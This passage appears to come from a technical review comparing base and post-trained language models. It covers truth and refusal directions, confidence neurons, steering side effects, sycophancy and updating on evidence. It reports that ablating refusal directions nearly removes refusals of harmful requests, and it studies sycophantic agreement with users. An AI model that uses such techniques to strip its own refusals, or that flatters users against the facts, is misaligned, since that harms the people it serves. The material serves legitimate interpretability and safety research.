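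In Llama, the failures occurred mainly on negated statements and number comparisons. When the researchers patched from the fine-tuned model into the base model, the largest difference from the base model's own map was 0.8 to 1.0 on these datasets, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 in the other direction. On plain statements about cities, the figures were 0.3 and 0.2, respectively. The new representations may therefore concern how the model processes negations and comparisons rather than the facts it stores. Mistral's results were less regular, and on one set of number comparisons, patching into the base model worked better than the reverse.

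### The truth direction carries over

For truthfulness, Du and colleagues computed a difference of means between true and false statements in each version, at the same layer and token position, and the resulting directions had high cosine similarities. They then used the base model's direction to classify statements in the post-trained models and to steer their answers. The table gives results for two of the six test datasets in Llama-3.1-8B. The steering effect is the share of the largest possible shift, so 1 means that all the probability moved to the intended answer.

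| Test | Fine-tuned, own direction | Fine-tuned, base direction | Instruct, own direction | Instruct, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, cities | 84.5% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Probe accuracy, scientific facts | 77.6% | 77.7% | 82.5% | 80.9% |
| Steering effect, cities | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Steering effect, scientific facts | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction worked about as well as the post-trained model's own, and results for Mistral's instruct version were similar. The clearest exception was Llama-2-13B, where the probe trained on the base model was 63% accurate on scientific facts in the instruct model, compared with 79% for the probe trained on the instruct model itself. Steering with the base direction still worked on the same facts.

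#### A better use of the same information

Post-training can change a model's judgements even when its truth direction stays stable. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes with the models' own answers in six open base models and their post-trained versions. The probes detected truth almost perfectly in every model, on statements with and without "not". But several base models judged the negated statements poorly, and post-training corrected their answers.

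Laubrock looked for the change by joining the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of another and by exchanging activations between versions. The correction depended on weights in the middle layers. From the middle of the network onwards, activations at the tokens after the statement, where the model forms its answer, carried the correction. Activations on the statement itself also contributed in earlier layers, strongly in one of the four models tested. Post-training therefore mainly changed how these models used information they already had. This could also explain why post-trained activations on negated statements often failed in Du and colleagues' base models.

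The same kind of change can make answers worse. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, probes again separated the two kinds of text well, but post-training made the models' answers less sensitive to the difference on average.

#### Sycophantic lies move away

The truth direction in these comparisons comes from plain factual statements, but Ying and colleagues found that post-training changes how factual truth relates to sycophantic lies. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The probes' directions also became less similar, and Qwen models showed the same pattern.

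Ying and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic, although comparing versions can't show that the change in geometry causes the behaviour. The two studies are compatible, because post-training can preserve the direction for facts about cities while moving a related direction, for honesty towards a user, further away from it.

### The refusal direction changes

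Du and colleagues computed refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They ablated each direction on harmful prompts and added it on harmless ones. The table shows how often the Llama-3.1-8B models refused. A reply counted as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't".

| Model and prompts | No intervention | Base direction | Fine-tuned direction | Instruct direction |
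|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, harmful | 21% | 17% | – | – |
| Fine-tuned, harmful | 99% | 99% | 79% | – |
| Instruct, harmful | 98% | 95% | 36% | 1% |
| Base, harmless | 1% | 59% | – | – |
| Fine-tuned, harmless | 1% | 85% | 100% | – |
| Instruct, harmless | 0% | 8% | 98% | 100% |

The instruct model's own refusal direction raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 0% to 100%, but the base model's direction raised them only to 8%. The base direction also had a very low cosine similarity with the instruct and fine-tuned models' directions. But it made the fine-tuned model refuse 85% of harmless prompts. Du and colleagues suggest that this model may be easier to push into refusing.

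The base model refuses few harmful requests, so its difference of means should contain less refusal than the instruct model's. But this alone cannot explain a very low cosine. Suppose harm contributes a vector *h* and refusal contributes a vector *r*, and both vectors are the same in the two models. Then the base direction is about *h* + 0.2*r* and the instruct direction is about *h* + 0.98*r*. If *h* and *r* are perpendicular, the cosine between the two directions is at least 0.75, whatever the lengths of *h* and *r*.

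The refusal directions may also differ because of how the researchers extracted them. They used a different prompt template for the base model and chose the token position that worked best for each version. In Llama, this was the fourth token from the end of the prompt for the base model, the second from the end for the fine-tuned model and the last for the instruct model. Directions can differ between positions even within one model. The truth directions did not have this problem, so the difference in methods partly accounts for why truth directions appear stable while refusal directions appear to change.

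Two smaller comparisons used the same layer and position for both versions. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the base direction lowered the instruct model's refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 87%, while ablating its own direction lowered them to 0%, which is better evidence of a real change. But in Qwen 1.5 0.5B, ablating the base direction lowered refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% for the model's own direction. Ablation ignores a direction's length, so these differences can't be explained by the base direction being too short, which was a possible explanation when the researchers added the direction instead.

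#### Base models already refuse

Language models already refuse some harmful requests before post-training, and post-training makes them refuse more often. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions.

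Kissane and colleagues also took refusal directions from both the base and post-trained versions and applied them to the base models. In Gemma and Qwen, adding either direction raised the refusal rate for harmful requests above 88%, and ablation nearly eliminated refusals. They conclude that post-training strengthens a mechanism that these base models already use.

Gemma and Qwen may have learned to refuse from chatbot conversations in their pretraining data. LLaMA 1's data predate ChatGPT, and its results were less clear. Its base model still refused about half of the requests, but ablation did not stop the refusals. Steering the model with its own direction often produced what the researchers call an "incompetent refusal", a reply that it doesn't understand or can't help. These replies resemble knowledge refusals more than safety refusals, so post-training might also change the stated reason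 for refusing.

"Base model" is also a loose category. Commenters on the post pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and that Qwen2's developers had added instruction data. Pythia 12B, an older model, refused only 13% of harmful requests with a plain prompt, but refused all of them when the prompt introduced a helpful and polite assistant, though some refusals were incompetent. A base model may therefore refuse because an assistant in such a text would refuse.

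#### Why transfer might work in only one direction

The chat direction works in Gemma's base model, but the base direction has little effect in the instruct model. One possible explanation is that post-training extends an existing signal. Suppose the base model represents refusal along *r* and the instruct model along *r* + 3*n*, where *r* and *n* are perpendicular unit vectors. Adding *r* + 3*n* to the base model supplies everything it needs. Adding *r* to the instruct model supplies only a tenth of its usual signal:

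$$\frac{r^\top (r+3n)}{\lVert r+3n \rVert^2} = \frac{1}{10}$$

By the same calculation, ablating *r* would leave nine-tenths of the instruct model's signal. Ablating the instruct direction would also remove only a tenth of the base model's signal, but Kissane and colleagues found that this ablation nearly stopped the base model's refusals. This explanation therefore works only if those refusals are so marginal that a small reduction in signal stops them. Otherwise, the two directions must overlap more than in this example.

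#### Following refusal through training

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, followed OLMo-2-1B through its released checkpoints, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The base model rarely refused, and ablating its refusal direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the harmful prompts and had a working refusal direction. That direction was already closely aligned with the final model's, although ablation had a larger effect at the later checkpoints. In this small model, the direction therefore seems to form by the end of supervised fine-tuning. The stages differed in both data and method, so the comparison can't isolate what any one stage does.

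Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, varied the training method instead. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests in three ways: by imitating replies, by imitating replies that begin with reasoning about safety, and by learning to prefer one reply over another. Each method produced a different refusal direction, and all three differed from the base model's. The directions from plain imitation and preference training were the most alike, with a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.8 in Gemma's later layers.

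Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the differences, because directions recomputed from other samples of prompts usually had cosine similarities above 0.9 with the originals. The models that reason before answering may differ partly because they do not have to begin a refusal with their first word.

Pretraining can also affect refusal in ways that appear only after later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that differed in the last part of their pretraining data. The six versions refused harmful requests at similar rates after supervised fine-tuning, but diverged when given the same preference training. This result concerns behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the models' refusal directions differed from the start.

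### Entropy neurons and the change in confidence

Post-trained models are often more overconfident than their base versions. Du and colleagues asked whether entropy neurons could explain the increase. These neurons adjust output confidence with little effect on which token is most likely. For each model, they took the neurons in the last MLP whose output weights were in the largest quarter, then selected the ten whose direct effect was most even across all tokens.

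The base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B shared eight to ten of the ten entropy neurons compared, and those of Llama-2-13B shared all ten. The shared neurons also had nearly the same ratio of weights to effect on the tokens in both versions. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons do not account for the change in confidence.

The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that post-training did not replace these neurons or substantially change what they write. This comparison used only output weights, but a neuron's effect also depends on how active it is. If post-training changed the activations that reach an entropy neuron, the neuron could become less active and leave the model more confident, even with the same output weights. Fixing these neurons' activity in both versions and measuring how much of the confidence gap disappears would test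 this directly.

The comparison also covers only one mechanism of output confidence, so it doesn't show whether post-training changes the model's internal estimate of its own correctness or the confidence it states in words.

### Which features training separates

Refusal provides the best evidence here that the features are separable. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmful requests rose from 21% in the base model to 98% in the instruct model, while the fact maps and the truth direction changed little. Training can therefore change refusal a lot without changing the maps or the truth direction nearly as much. But the maps show where facts matter, not how many the model knows, so testing whether training changed refusal and left knowledge intact would also require comparing the two versions' factual accuracy.

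The measures for knowledge, truthfulness and confidence all stayed roughly the same, so the results give much less reason to separate these three from one another. Ravfogel and colleagues found that related measures also grow together during pretraining. They gave checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B factual statements after a context that was either entirely true or entirely false. They measured how often the model completed the last fact correctly, how well a probe detected whether the context was true, and how much more uncertain the model was after a false context.

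| Training step | Facts completed | Truth probe, AUROC | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Recall of facts rose fastest and then levelled off, while the entropy gap kept growing. These different rates suggest that the three measures do not reflect exactly the same thing. All three may have risen because they depend on one another, since a model can't recognise a false statement without knowing the relevant fact, or because the model improved generally during training.

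It is also hard to say which of the four features post-training changes most, because Du and colleagues measured them differently. They used a correlation between maps for knowledge, cosine similarity and transfer tests for truth and refusal, and a count of shared neurons for confidence. A correlation of 0.98 can't be compared directly with an overlap of eight neurons out of ten. The truth direction comes from short factual statements and the refusal direction from instructions. The paper and its appendices don't compare these two directions or test whether steering along one changes the behaviour associated with the other.

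## Whether changing one feature changes the others

A developer who wants a model to stop naming authors for *The Salt Ledgers of Quellmouth* could steer it away from false answers. If truthfulness and refusal can be controlled independently, the steered model will still refuse to forge a letter by George Eliot. Steering studies usually check for only a few side effects, such as worse reasoning or lower accuracy on TruthfulQA. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *SteeringControl*, that checks for many more, and renamed it SteeringSafety for its 2026 version at ICML.

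### Measuring side effects

SteeringSafety combines 18 datasets in nine areas. One area covers refusal of harmful requests, two cover hallucination (contradicting a text supplied in the prompt or getting facts wrong from memory), and two cover bias. The other four are reasoning, social behaviour (including sycophancy), "epistemic integrity" (including TruthfulQA), and moral and political judgement. The main experiments used post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B.

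All five steering methods compute a direction from contrasting prompts. Three use a difference of means, and two use a main axis along which the activations vary. Two of the five then ablate the direction, and the other three add a multiple of it.

Let *y* be a model's score on a dataset, from 0 to 1, and let the star mark its score after steering. With *B* as the datasets for the steered behaviour and *D* as the datasets for other behaviours, the benchmark's two measures are

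$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \frac{y_b^* - y_b}{1 - y_b}, \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} (y_d^* - y_d)^2}$$

Suppose steering raises a model's score for avoiding hallucinations from 0.60 to 0.70. The effectiveness is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. If the scores on four other datasets change by −12, +4, 0 and 0 percentage points, the entanglement is $\sqrt{(144+16)/4}$, or 6.3 points. This is higher than the average size of the changes, 4 points, because squaring gives large changes more weight. Squaring also removes the sign, so Siu and colleagues separately report the share of the squared change that was harmful, which in this example is 144/160, or 90%.

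They steered models towards fewer hallucinations, less bias, or fewer refusals of harmful requests. The table shows entanglement in percentage points for two of these goals, with the harmful share in brackets.

| Area affected | Steering against refusal | Steering against hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) |
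| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | – |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) |

Weakening refusal had its largest side effects on social behaviour, especially sycophancy and claims to have human traits. Part of this may be a direct result of refusing less, since a model that stops declining to act as a user's close friend will do worse on tests of this behaviour. The effect on moral judgement is harder to explain this way, because the model only had to choose between fixed answers to ethical dilemmas.

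Factual accuracy changed less. The figure of 6.6 for epistemic integrity combines TruthfulQA with a test of whether the model distorts a text when rephrasing it, and most of the squared change was an improvement. Siu and colleagues found relatively small changes on TruthfulQA and the reasoning tests for most models and methods. Researchers who ran only those tests would have missed the largest side effects.

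Steering against hallucination changed refusal by only 0.8 points, which is weak evidence that the two are separate because the steering also had little effect on hallucination. The effect was especially small for facts recalled from memory, where no model scored above 16% on the validation questions. Only the two ablation methods weakened refusal substantially, so averages over all five methods probably understate the side effects of those two.

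Steering can also have opposite effects within one area. When the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B towards moral answers, two methods made it contradict supplied texts less often but make more factual errors when answering from memory.

### Filtering directions and steering only some prompts

Siu and colleagues tested two ways to limit the side effects of steering. The first checks for general changes in the model's output. It discards a direction if steering with it changes the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. A shift from 50–50 to about 71–29 between two tokens would be close to that limit.

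In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing the filter often made steering slightly more effective but increased entanglement. The filter can also be too strict. In Gemma 2 2B, it rejected every refusal direction for one ablation method.

The second safeguard, conditional steering, steers the model only when a prompt's activations pass a similarity test. Most of the best trade-offs in the same two larger models used it, and it often reduced entanglement considerably with only a slight loss of effectiveness. But it works by not steering on unrelated prompts, so its success does not show that the features are separate. When a prompt does trigger steering, refusal and moral judgement may still change together.

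The way a method applies a direction also matters. One of the two ablation methods removes the component along the direction, while the other resets it to its average on the contrasting prompts, which for refusal are harmless requests. When the target was refusal, resetting was about twice as effective per unit of entanglement in Qwen2.5-7B (9.7 against 4.6) but slightly less effective in the 1.5-billion-parameter version (4.0 against 4.7). The methods also intervene at different places in the network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of resetting, but it suggests that some side effects come from the intervention rather than from how the model arranges its features.

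### Attention heads shared by false answers and refusal

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect on refusal in post-trained Llama-3-8B. Two existing methods for improving truthfulness raised the model's TruthfulQA scores but also made it give more unsafe replies to harmful requests. The researchers then trained a small add-on to find a single direction associated with false answers, and steered the model away from it.

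With moderate steering, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 14.4% to 15.6%, and unsafe replies on one set of harmful requests rose from 0.8% to 2.2%. With the strongest steering, accuracy rose to 26.1% and unsafe replies to 74.8%. Because accuracy kept rising, the strongest steering did not simply break the model, but it may also disturb many other things. Steering with random directions of the same length would show how much of the lost refusal comes from general disturbance.

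Steering strength may partly explain why SteeringSafety found so little effect on refusal. Mahmoud and colleagues also found only small effects with gentle steering, and the filter in SteeringSafety discards directions that disturb the model too much. The two studies used different models and training data as well.

To find the source of the trade-off, Mahmoud and colleagues switched off one attention head at a time and measured how far the log-probabilities of a right and a wrong answer fell. They scored each head by the difference:

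$$C = I_{\text{wrong}} - I_{\text{right}}$$

If switching off a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and of the right answer by 0.1, its score is the difference, 0.4, which means the head supports the wrong answer more than the right one. The researchers used the same calculation for refusals and unsafe replies to find heads that support refusal. Many heads supported both false answers and refusal, and steering towards factual accuracy reduced the influence of both groups. Suppressing 20 of the shared heads made the model give more unsafe replies.

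This shows that the shared heads matter for refusal, but not that false answers and refusal share a feature. Each attention head in this model outputs 128 numbers, enough to carry one signal for false answers and another for refusal along perpendicular directions. Reducing the head's whole output would weaken both signals.

#### Protecting refusal during training

The remedy that Mahmoud and colleagues propose depends on separating signals within the shared heads. They train a sparse autoencoder on the heads' outputs, keep the features linked to refusal, and discard those also linked to false answers. During further training, they remove from each update *g* the part that lies in the space spanned by the refusal features:

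$$g^{\perp} = g - \Pi_{\text{refusal}}\, g$$

They tested the remedy while training Llama-3-8B on common-sense questions, so the results do not show whether it would repair the damage from truthfulness steering. The table compares the remedy with ordinary training of a small set of added weights.

| | Before training | Ordinary training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the trained task | 45.8% | 80.8% | 82.7% |
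| Average accuracy on seven tasks | 67.2% | 76.4% | 75.1% |
| Unsafe replies, first set | 0.8% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Unsafe replies, second set | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA, one correct option | 34.8% | 33.2% | 36.5% |

The model learned the task and kept its refusals. Unsafe replies stayed below 5% even when some of the training examples were harmful. But the remedy used 200 harmful prompts that ordinary training did not, so some of its advantage may come from those prompts.

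### Steering two kinds of agreement apart

Some related behaviours seem much easier to control separately. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) studied sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and exaggerated praise of the user. Agreement is sycophantic if a user says that Dickens wrote *Middlemarch* and the model agrees despite knowing better, and genuine if the user says that Eliot wrote it and the model agrees. The researchers used arithmetic problems and simple facts that each model had answered correctly without a user's opinion in the prompt.

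For each behaviour, the researchers computed a direction as the difference of means between replies that showed it and all other replies. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers but about 0.07 by layer 25. The researchers steered three post-trained models along each direction. The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over layers. The "other" column gives the larger of the changes in the two non-target behaviours.

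| Model | Sycophantic agreement: target | Other | Genuine agreement: target | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 | 1.0 | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 2.2 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues call steering at a layer selective if the target behaviour changes by at least three points and at least three times as much as any other. By this standard, steering sycophantic agreement was selective at 54% of layers in Qwen3-30B, 25% in Qwen3-4B and 41% in Llama-3.1-8B. For genuine agreement, the figures were 31%, 17% and 28%.

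This test is easier to pass because the unsteered models already agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. The researchers therefore steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A direction that encouraged agreement of both kinds would still look selective in these tests. Adding it would raise sycophantic agreement while genuine agreement stayed at its maximum, and subtracting it would lower genuine agreement while sycophantic agreement stayed near zero.

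A harder test on questions from TruthfulQA partly avoids this problem, because unsteered Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies. Steering sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed the most affected other behaviour, and the ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9. But only 6.2% of the unsteered replies agreed with a true claim, so genuine agreement had little room to fall.

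In long conversations where users pressed a false belief, the direction for sycophantic agreement made Qwen3-30B give in earlier, and its effect on that timing was 13 times that of the direction for genuine agreement. For the number of times the model changed its position, the ratio between the two effects was only 1.4.

#### Agreement and truth as the underlying features

The two kinds of agreement may not each need a feature of their own. Let *a* be a direction for agreeing with the user and *t* a perpendicular direction for giving a true answer. Sycophantic agreement is then *a* − *t*, and genuine agreement is *a* + *t*. Correct and incorrect disagreement are −*a* + *t* and −*a* − *t*. If all four are equally common, the differences of means for the two kinds of agreement are proportional to *a* − *t* and *a* + *t*, so

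$$\cos(a-t,\; a+t) = \frac{\lVert a \rVert^2 - \lVert t \rVert^2}{\lVert a \rVert^2 + \lVert t \rVert^2}$$

The cosine is close to 1 when the truth signal is weak and 0 when the truth and agreement signals are equally strong. A truth signal that grows through the network could therefore produce the drop from 0.99 to 0.07. Steering along *a* − *t* would encourage both agreement and falsehood. Together, these effects would raise sycophantic agreement, but they would oppose each other for genuine agreement.

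On this account, the separation is clean because agreement and truth can be controlled separately. That would still be evidence that truthfulness is a separable feature, but it would not show that the model has a feature specifically for sycophancy.

### Resisting pressure while accepting evidence

A model that resists sycophancy should still change its answer when a user gives it a good reason. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often models abandoned right answers when pressured without evidence, and how often they corrected wrong answers when given evidence. They tested post-trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets.

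Training a model to resist pressure often made it less likely to change its answer in response to evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, such training reduced yielding to pressure on one fact-checking dataset by 32.9 points, but it also reduced updating on evidence by 48.9 to 53.7 points, depending on how the user presented the evidence. Training for both goals together still left a trade-off in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

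The behaviours also seemed to share internal parts. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 MLP neurons that contributed most to each behaviour were the same, depending on the model, as were 26 to 35 of the top 50 attention heads. The cosine similarity between the steering directions for yielding and updating ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across models and datasets.

Part of this similarity may come from the baseline. For both behaviours, Ma and colleagues compared activations after the user's second message with activations when there was no second message, so both directions include the effect of receiving any follow-up. If this shared effect were 1.2 times as strong as the part specific to each behaviour, and the specific parts were perpendicular, the cosine would be about 0.6. A neutral follow-up, such as a request to repeat the answer, would be a better baseline.

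Ma and colleagues tried to separate the two directions by removing from each the part that lay along the other. They counted a steering setting as selective if it improved updating for both ways of presenting evidence without increasing yielding. On TruthfulQA, the total number of selective settings rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. By model, the number rose from 0 to 3 in Llama-3.2-3B, from 3 to 5 in Gemma 3 4B and from 0 to 1 in Qwen3-8B, but fell from 2 to 1 in Llama-3.1-8B.

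This is modest evidence for separate control. If yielding and updating each had an even chance of improving, and the two measures of updating always moved together, about 9 of the 36 settings would count as selective by chance. If all three measures varied independently, about 4.5 would. The best setting for Gemma used the original directions. It reduced yielding by 10.3 points and improved the two measures of updating by 6.2 and 9.9 points.

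### Shared features or impure steering

If steering against false answers weakens refusal, the model may use one feature for both. Or it may have two features, and the steering vector contains some of each. Or the vector may directly change only one feature, from which a later layer computes refusal, as in the toy model where recognising a title suppresses refusal. In the last two cases, the features are distinct even though the steering affects both.

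*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) favours the view that sycophantic agreement and agreement with true statements are distinct features in post-trained Llama-3-8B. The two varied along largely different directions, but a steering vector made from the difference between disagreeing and agreeing replies had nearly equal components along both. Steering with this vector reduced sycophantic agreement by 89%, but it also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14% in one analysis and 20% in another.

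In the notation above, this vector contains *a* but not *t*, so it cannot target only false claims. However, the sycophantic replies mostly concerned matters of taste, such as cats and dogs, while the factual ones concerned science and history. The different directions may therefore reflect topic rather than two kinds of agreement. Buchan also cites a 2026 study of steering vectors for various behaviours, in which a vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicted how much it changed jailbreak success. This relation would appear if side effects came from impure vectors, but a shared feature would also produce it.

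An experiment on truthfulness and refusal could distinguish the explanations in three steps:

1. Find the refusal directions from separate data, and confirm on new prompts that they control refusal.
2. Remove the refusal part from the truthfulness vector, then adjust the steering strength until factual accuracy improves as much as it did with the original vector.
3. Repeat the steering while holding the activation's components along the refusal directions at their unsteered values in every later layer.

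If refusals remain after the second step, the original vector mixed more than one feature. If they remain only after the third, and accuracy still improves, the features are distinct but a later layer links them. If holding refusal fixed also cancels the gain in accuracy, the model probably uses the same feature for both. This last conclusion is credible only if the gain remains when an equal number of random directions are held fixed instead.

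The experiment should cover several refusal directions, because refusals might weaken through a direction the researchers missed. Accuracy and refusal rates should also start at levels where they can either rise or fall, to avoid the problem in the agreement experiments.

Vennemeyer and colleagues came close to the second step when they removed the directions for two of the three behaviours from Qwen3-30B and could still steer the third selectively. Ma and colleagues' mixed results suggest that removing the overlap is not enough in every model. It was also not enough for confidence in Gemma 4 31B, where stated confidence and option probability each still affected abstention after Kumaran removed their overlap. The third step could show whether a later layer combines these two signals, and whether similar combining explains the cross-effects between safety and knowledge refusals.

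Buchan proposes a further test: steering individual attention heads. Some heads may clearly distinguish the two kinds of agreement, and the distinction may become harder to target once their outputs mix in the residual stream. If so, steering individual heads should change one kind without changing the other. If the difference instead develops as the model writes its reply, steering heads at a single layer should still affect both.
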